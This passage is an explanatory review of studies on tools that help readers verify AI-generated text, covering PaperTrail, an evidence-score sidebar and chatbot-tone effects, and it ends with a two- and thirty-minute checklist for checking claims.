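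The red cards could be particularly useful. With a paragraph display, readers have to notice for themselves that the test in source 1 took place on the same day. PaperTrail could list this as an omission if it identified the timing as relevant.

The 26 researchers who tried PaperTrail worked at NASA. In each of two tasks, they had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word draft about papers on Mars exploration. Their average trust fell from 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary citation display to 3.68 with PaperTrail, the drop mentioned in the first section. The edited texts scored 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the draft was left unchanged.

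PaperTrail was also harder to use, with an average usability rating of 4.48 compared with 5.05. Its answers took about 90 seconds on average, and one participant found the interface too cluttered for a small laptop screen. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the fall in trust as healthy scepticism, but they didn't measure the accuracy of the drafts or of the participants' edits. If the drafts were mostly sound, people may have become too sceptical. As with CoSLR, putting known errors into the drafts would help settle this.

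PaperTrail's checks can also be wrong. PaperTrail flags evidence in an answer as possibly unsupported when its similarity to the evidence in the papers is below a threshold. The researchers chose that threshold after trying five examples. Similar sentences can also disagree, such as "quizzes raised scores" and "quizzes did not raise scores".

### Evidence indicators

An indicator gives readers a score, so they don't have to compare anything. Zhang and colleagues' version, Provenance Density, is a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have been verified. They tested it with 81 people, who each rated three short summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The summaries were about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and some were fabricated. The false history of silk, for example, credited an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed.

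Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with an AI label and one with the sidebar. The researchers set the sidebar to show strong evidence for every true summary and none for the fabricated one, rather than using the real scoring system. The table gives the average ratings, with the topics in brackets.

| | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) | −0.50 |
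| AI label | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | +1.66 |
| Always-correct indicator | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | +4.15 |

Without a signal, readers didn't detectably distinguish fabricated summaries from true ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fluent writing misled the readers, but the topics could also explain the result. The true summary without a signal was always about quantum computing, and readers may have found it less believable than a summary about tea or silk, whether or not it was true.

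A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people rate true summaries *g* points higher than fabricated ones, and that quantum computing costs a summary *t* points. If the label has no effect on discernment, the first two gaps are

*g* − *t* = −0.50

*g* + *t* = 1.66

The solution is *g* = 0.58 and *t* = 1.08. A topic difference of about one point could therefore explain why people seemed unable to judge the unlabelled summaries and why they seemed to do better with the label. It could also explain why true summaries scored higher with the label than without it, even though Zhang and colleagues write that the label made people discount accurate text.

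Topic is much less likely to explain the 4.15-point gap with the indicator. People clearly used the sidebar, and it helped them because it was always right. They could have judged every summary correctly by copying it without reading the text. The experiment shows that people will follow such an indicator, but not that a real one would be accurate enough to justify following it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the real score on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini. A second model, GPT-4o, judged 41 of the answers to be false. The score has two parts. The first measures evidence by searching the web for each claim and adding up the results. For the second, the model answers the same question five times, and the score is lowered if its answers contradict one another.

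| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | 0.47 |
| Consistency only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.54 |

The evidence score ranked true answers above false ones about as well as guessing, which would get 0.5. Adding it to the consistency score made the result worse.

The formula for the evidence score suggests why:

score = tanh[(1/5) × Σ (total weight of a claim's sources)^1.2]

The sum runs over all claims in the answer, and tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. A source gets more weight if its website has a good reputation and if the search result contains the capitalised words from the claim. The score doesn't depend on whether the page agrees with the claim, so a page that debunks a myth can raise the myth's score.

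The formula also adds up claims without dividing by the number of claims, so it favours longer answers. An answer with one claim and three perfect matches from reputable sites scores 0.63. An answer with two such claims scores 0.90, although each claim has the same amount of evidence.

Length may also help explain why answers to questions about common misconceptions averaged 0.79 on the combined score, while answers about recent events averaged 0.64. The misconception answers averaged 98 words, compared with 54 for the answers about recent events. Zhang and colleagues take the difference in scores as a sign that the score reflects how settled a subject is, but GPT-4o judged 25% of the misconception answers false, compared with 6% of the answers about recent events. GPT-4o had no reference answers for the recent events, so it may have missed some errors there.

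The two results can be combined in a rough estimate. Suppose the sidebar showed only "high" or "low", and people followed it as closely as they did in the experiment. The gap between their ratings of true and fabricated text would then be about

(2 × AUC − 1) × 4.15

This gives 4.15 points with a perfect indicator and about 0.3 points with one whose AUC is 0.54. The average also hides the worst case, in which a fabricated text gets a high score and convinces people who would otherwise have doubted it.

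Zhang and colleagues describe their experiment with readers as an upper bound on what the interface can do. They recommend testing indicators that are sometimes wrong, especially ones that give false text a high score.

### When readers can check for themselves

Readers who can search the web while they use a chatbot may not need a special display. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right about half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button that searched Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

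People still relied heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Everyone could search, so the study doesn't show how much worse they would have done without search.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened a page outside AI tools for every question, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to check because a chatbot that made a mistake may repeat it.

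Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers. But Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites conflict, such as which year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, so searching may work better for most questions.

People who consulted more AI tools tended to be more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting several tools as a way to check. However, people were no more accurate on the questions where they used more tools than usual. The advantage may therefore come from traits of the people who consult several tools.

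The study also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants got plain answers, and the others got the same content in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer of more help at the end. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a statistically significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (odds 1.9 times as high, *p* = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people generally a little more willing to agree, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

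Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with a wrong chatbot can rise without accuracy falling because each question had three wrong options, so someone could switch from another wrong option to the chatbot's.

The result also differs from Pak and colleagues' finding that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers. Politeness, such as a formal "please", may affect people differently from warmth, such as a row of emojis. Until researchers test both in one experiment, it is too early to conclude that a friendly tone is always harmful.

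### What to check in two minutes or thirty

Even with a good passage display, readers still have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. This check is often quick, so it comes early in both lists below. Researchers haven't tested the suggested order, and the times are rough.

With two minutes:

1. Find the conclusion and the piece of evidence it most depends on (30 seconds).
2. Ask whether they concern the same people, comparison and outcome (30 seconds). If they don't, and nothing in the text connects them, treat the conclusion as unsupported and stop.
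3. Open the citation for that evidence, search for a number or an unusual word, and read the paragraph around it (one minute).

The quiz passage fails at the second step, so a reader can reject its recommendation in a minute without opening a source.

With thirty minutes:

1. Do the two-minute check, but carry on if the conclusion fails, because the evidence may support a narrower one (2 minutes).
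2. Delete the transitions and praise, list the claims that remain, and mark the ones the conclusion depends on (5 minutes).
3. Open the citations for those claims. Compare the population, the size of the effect and the degree of certainty with what the text says (10 minutes).
4. Write out the warrant and look for a likely case in which the evidence is true and the conclusion false. Replace any important term with its definition (5 minutes).
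5. Find out how the main source reached its result, and whether the other sources are independent of it (5 minutes).
6. Check one or two of the remaining citations at random (3 minutes).
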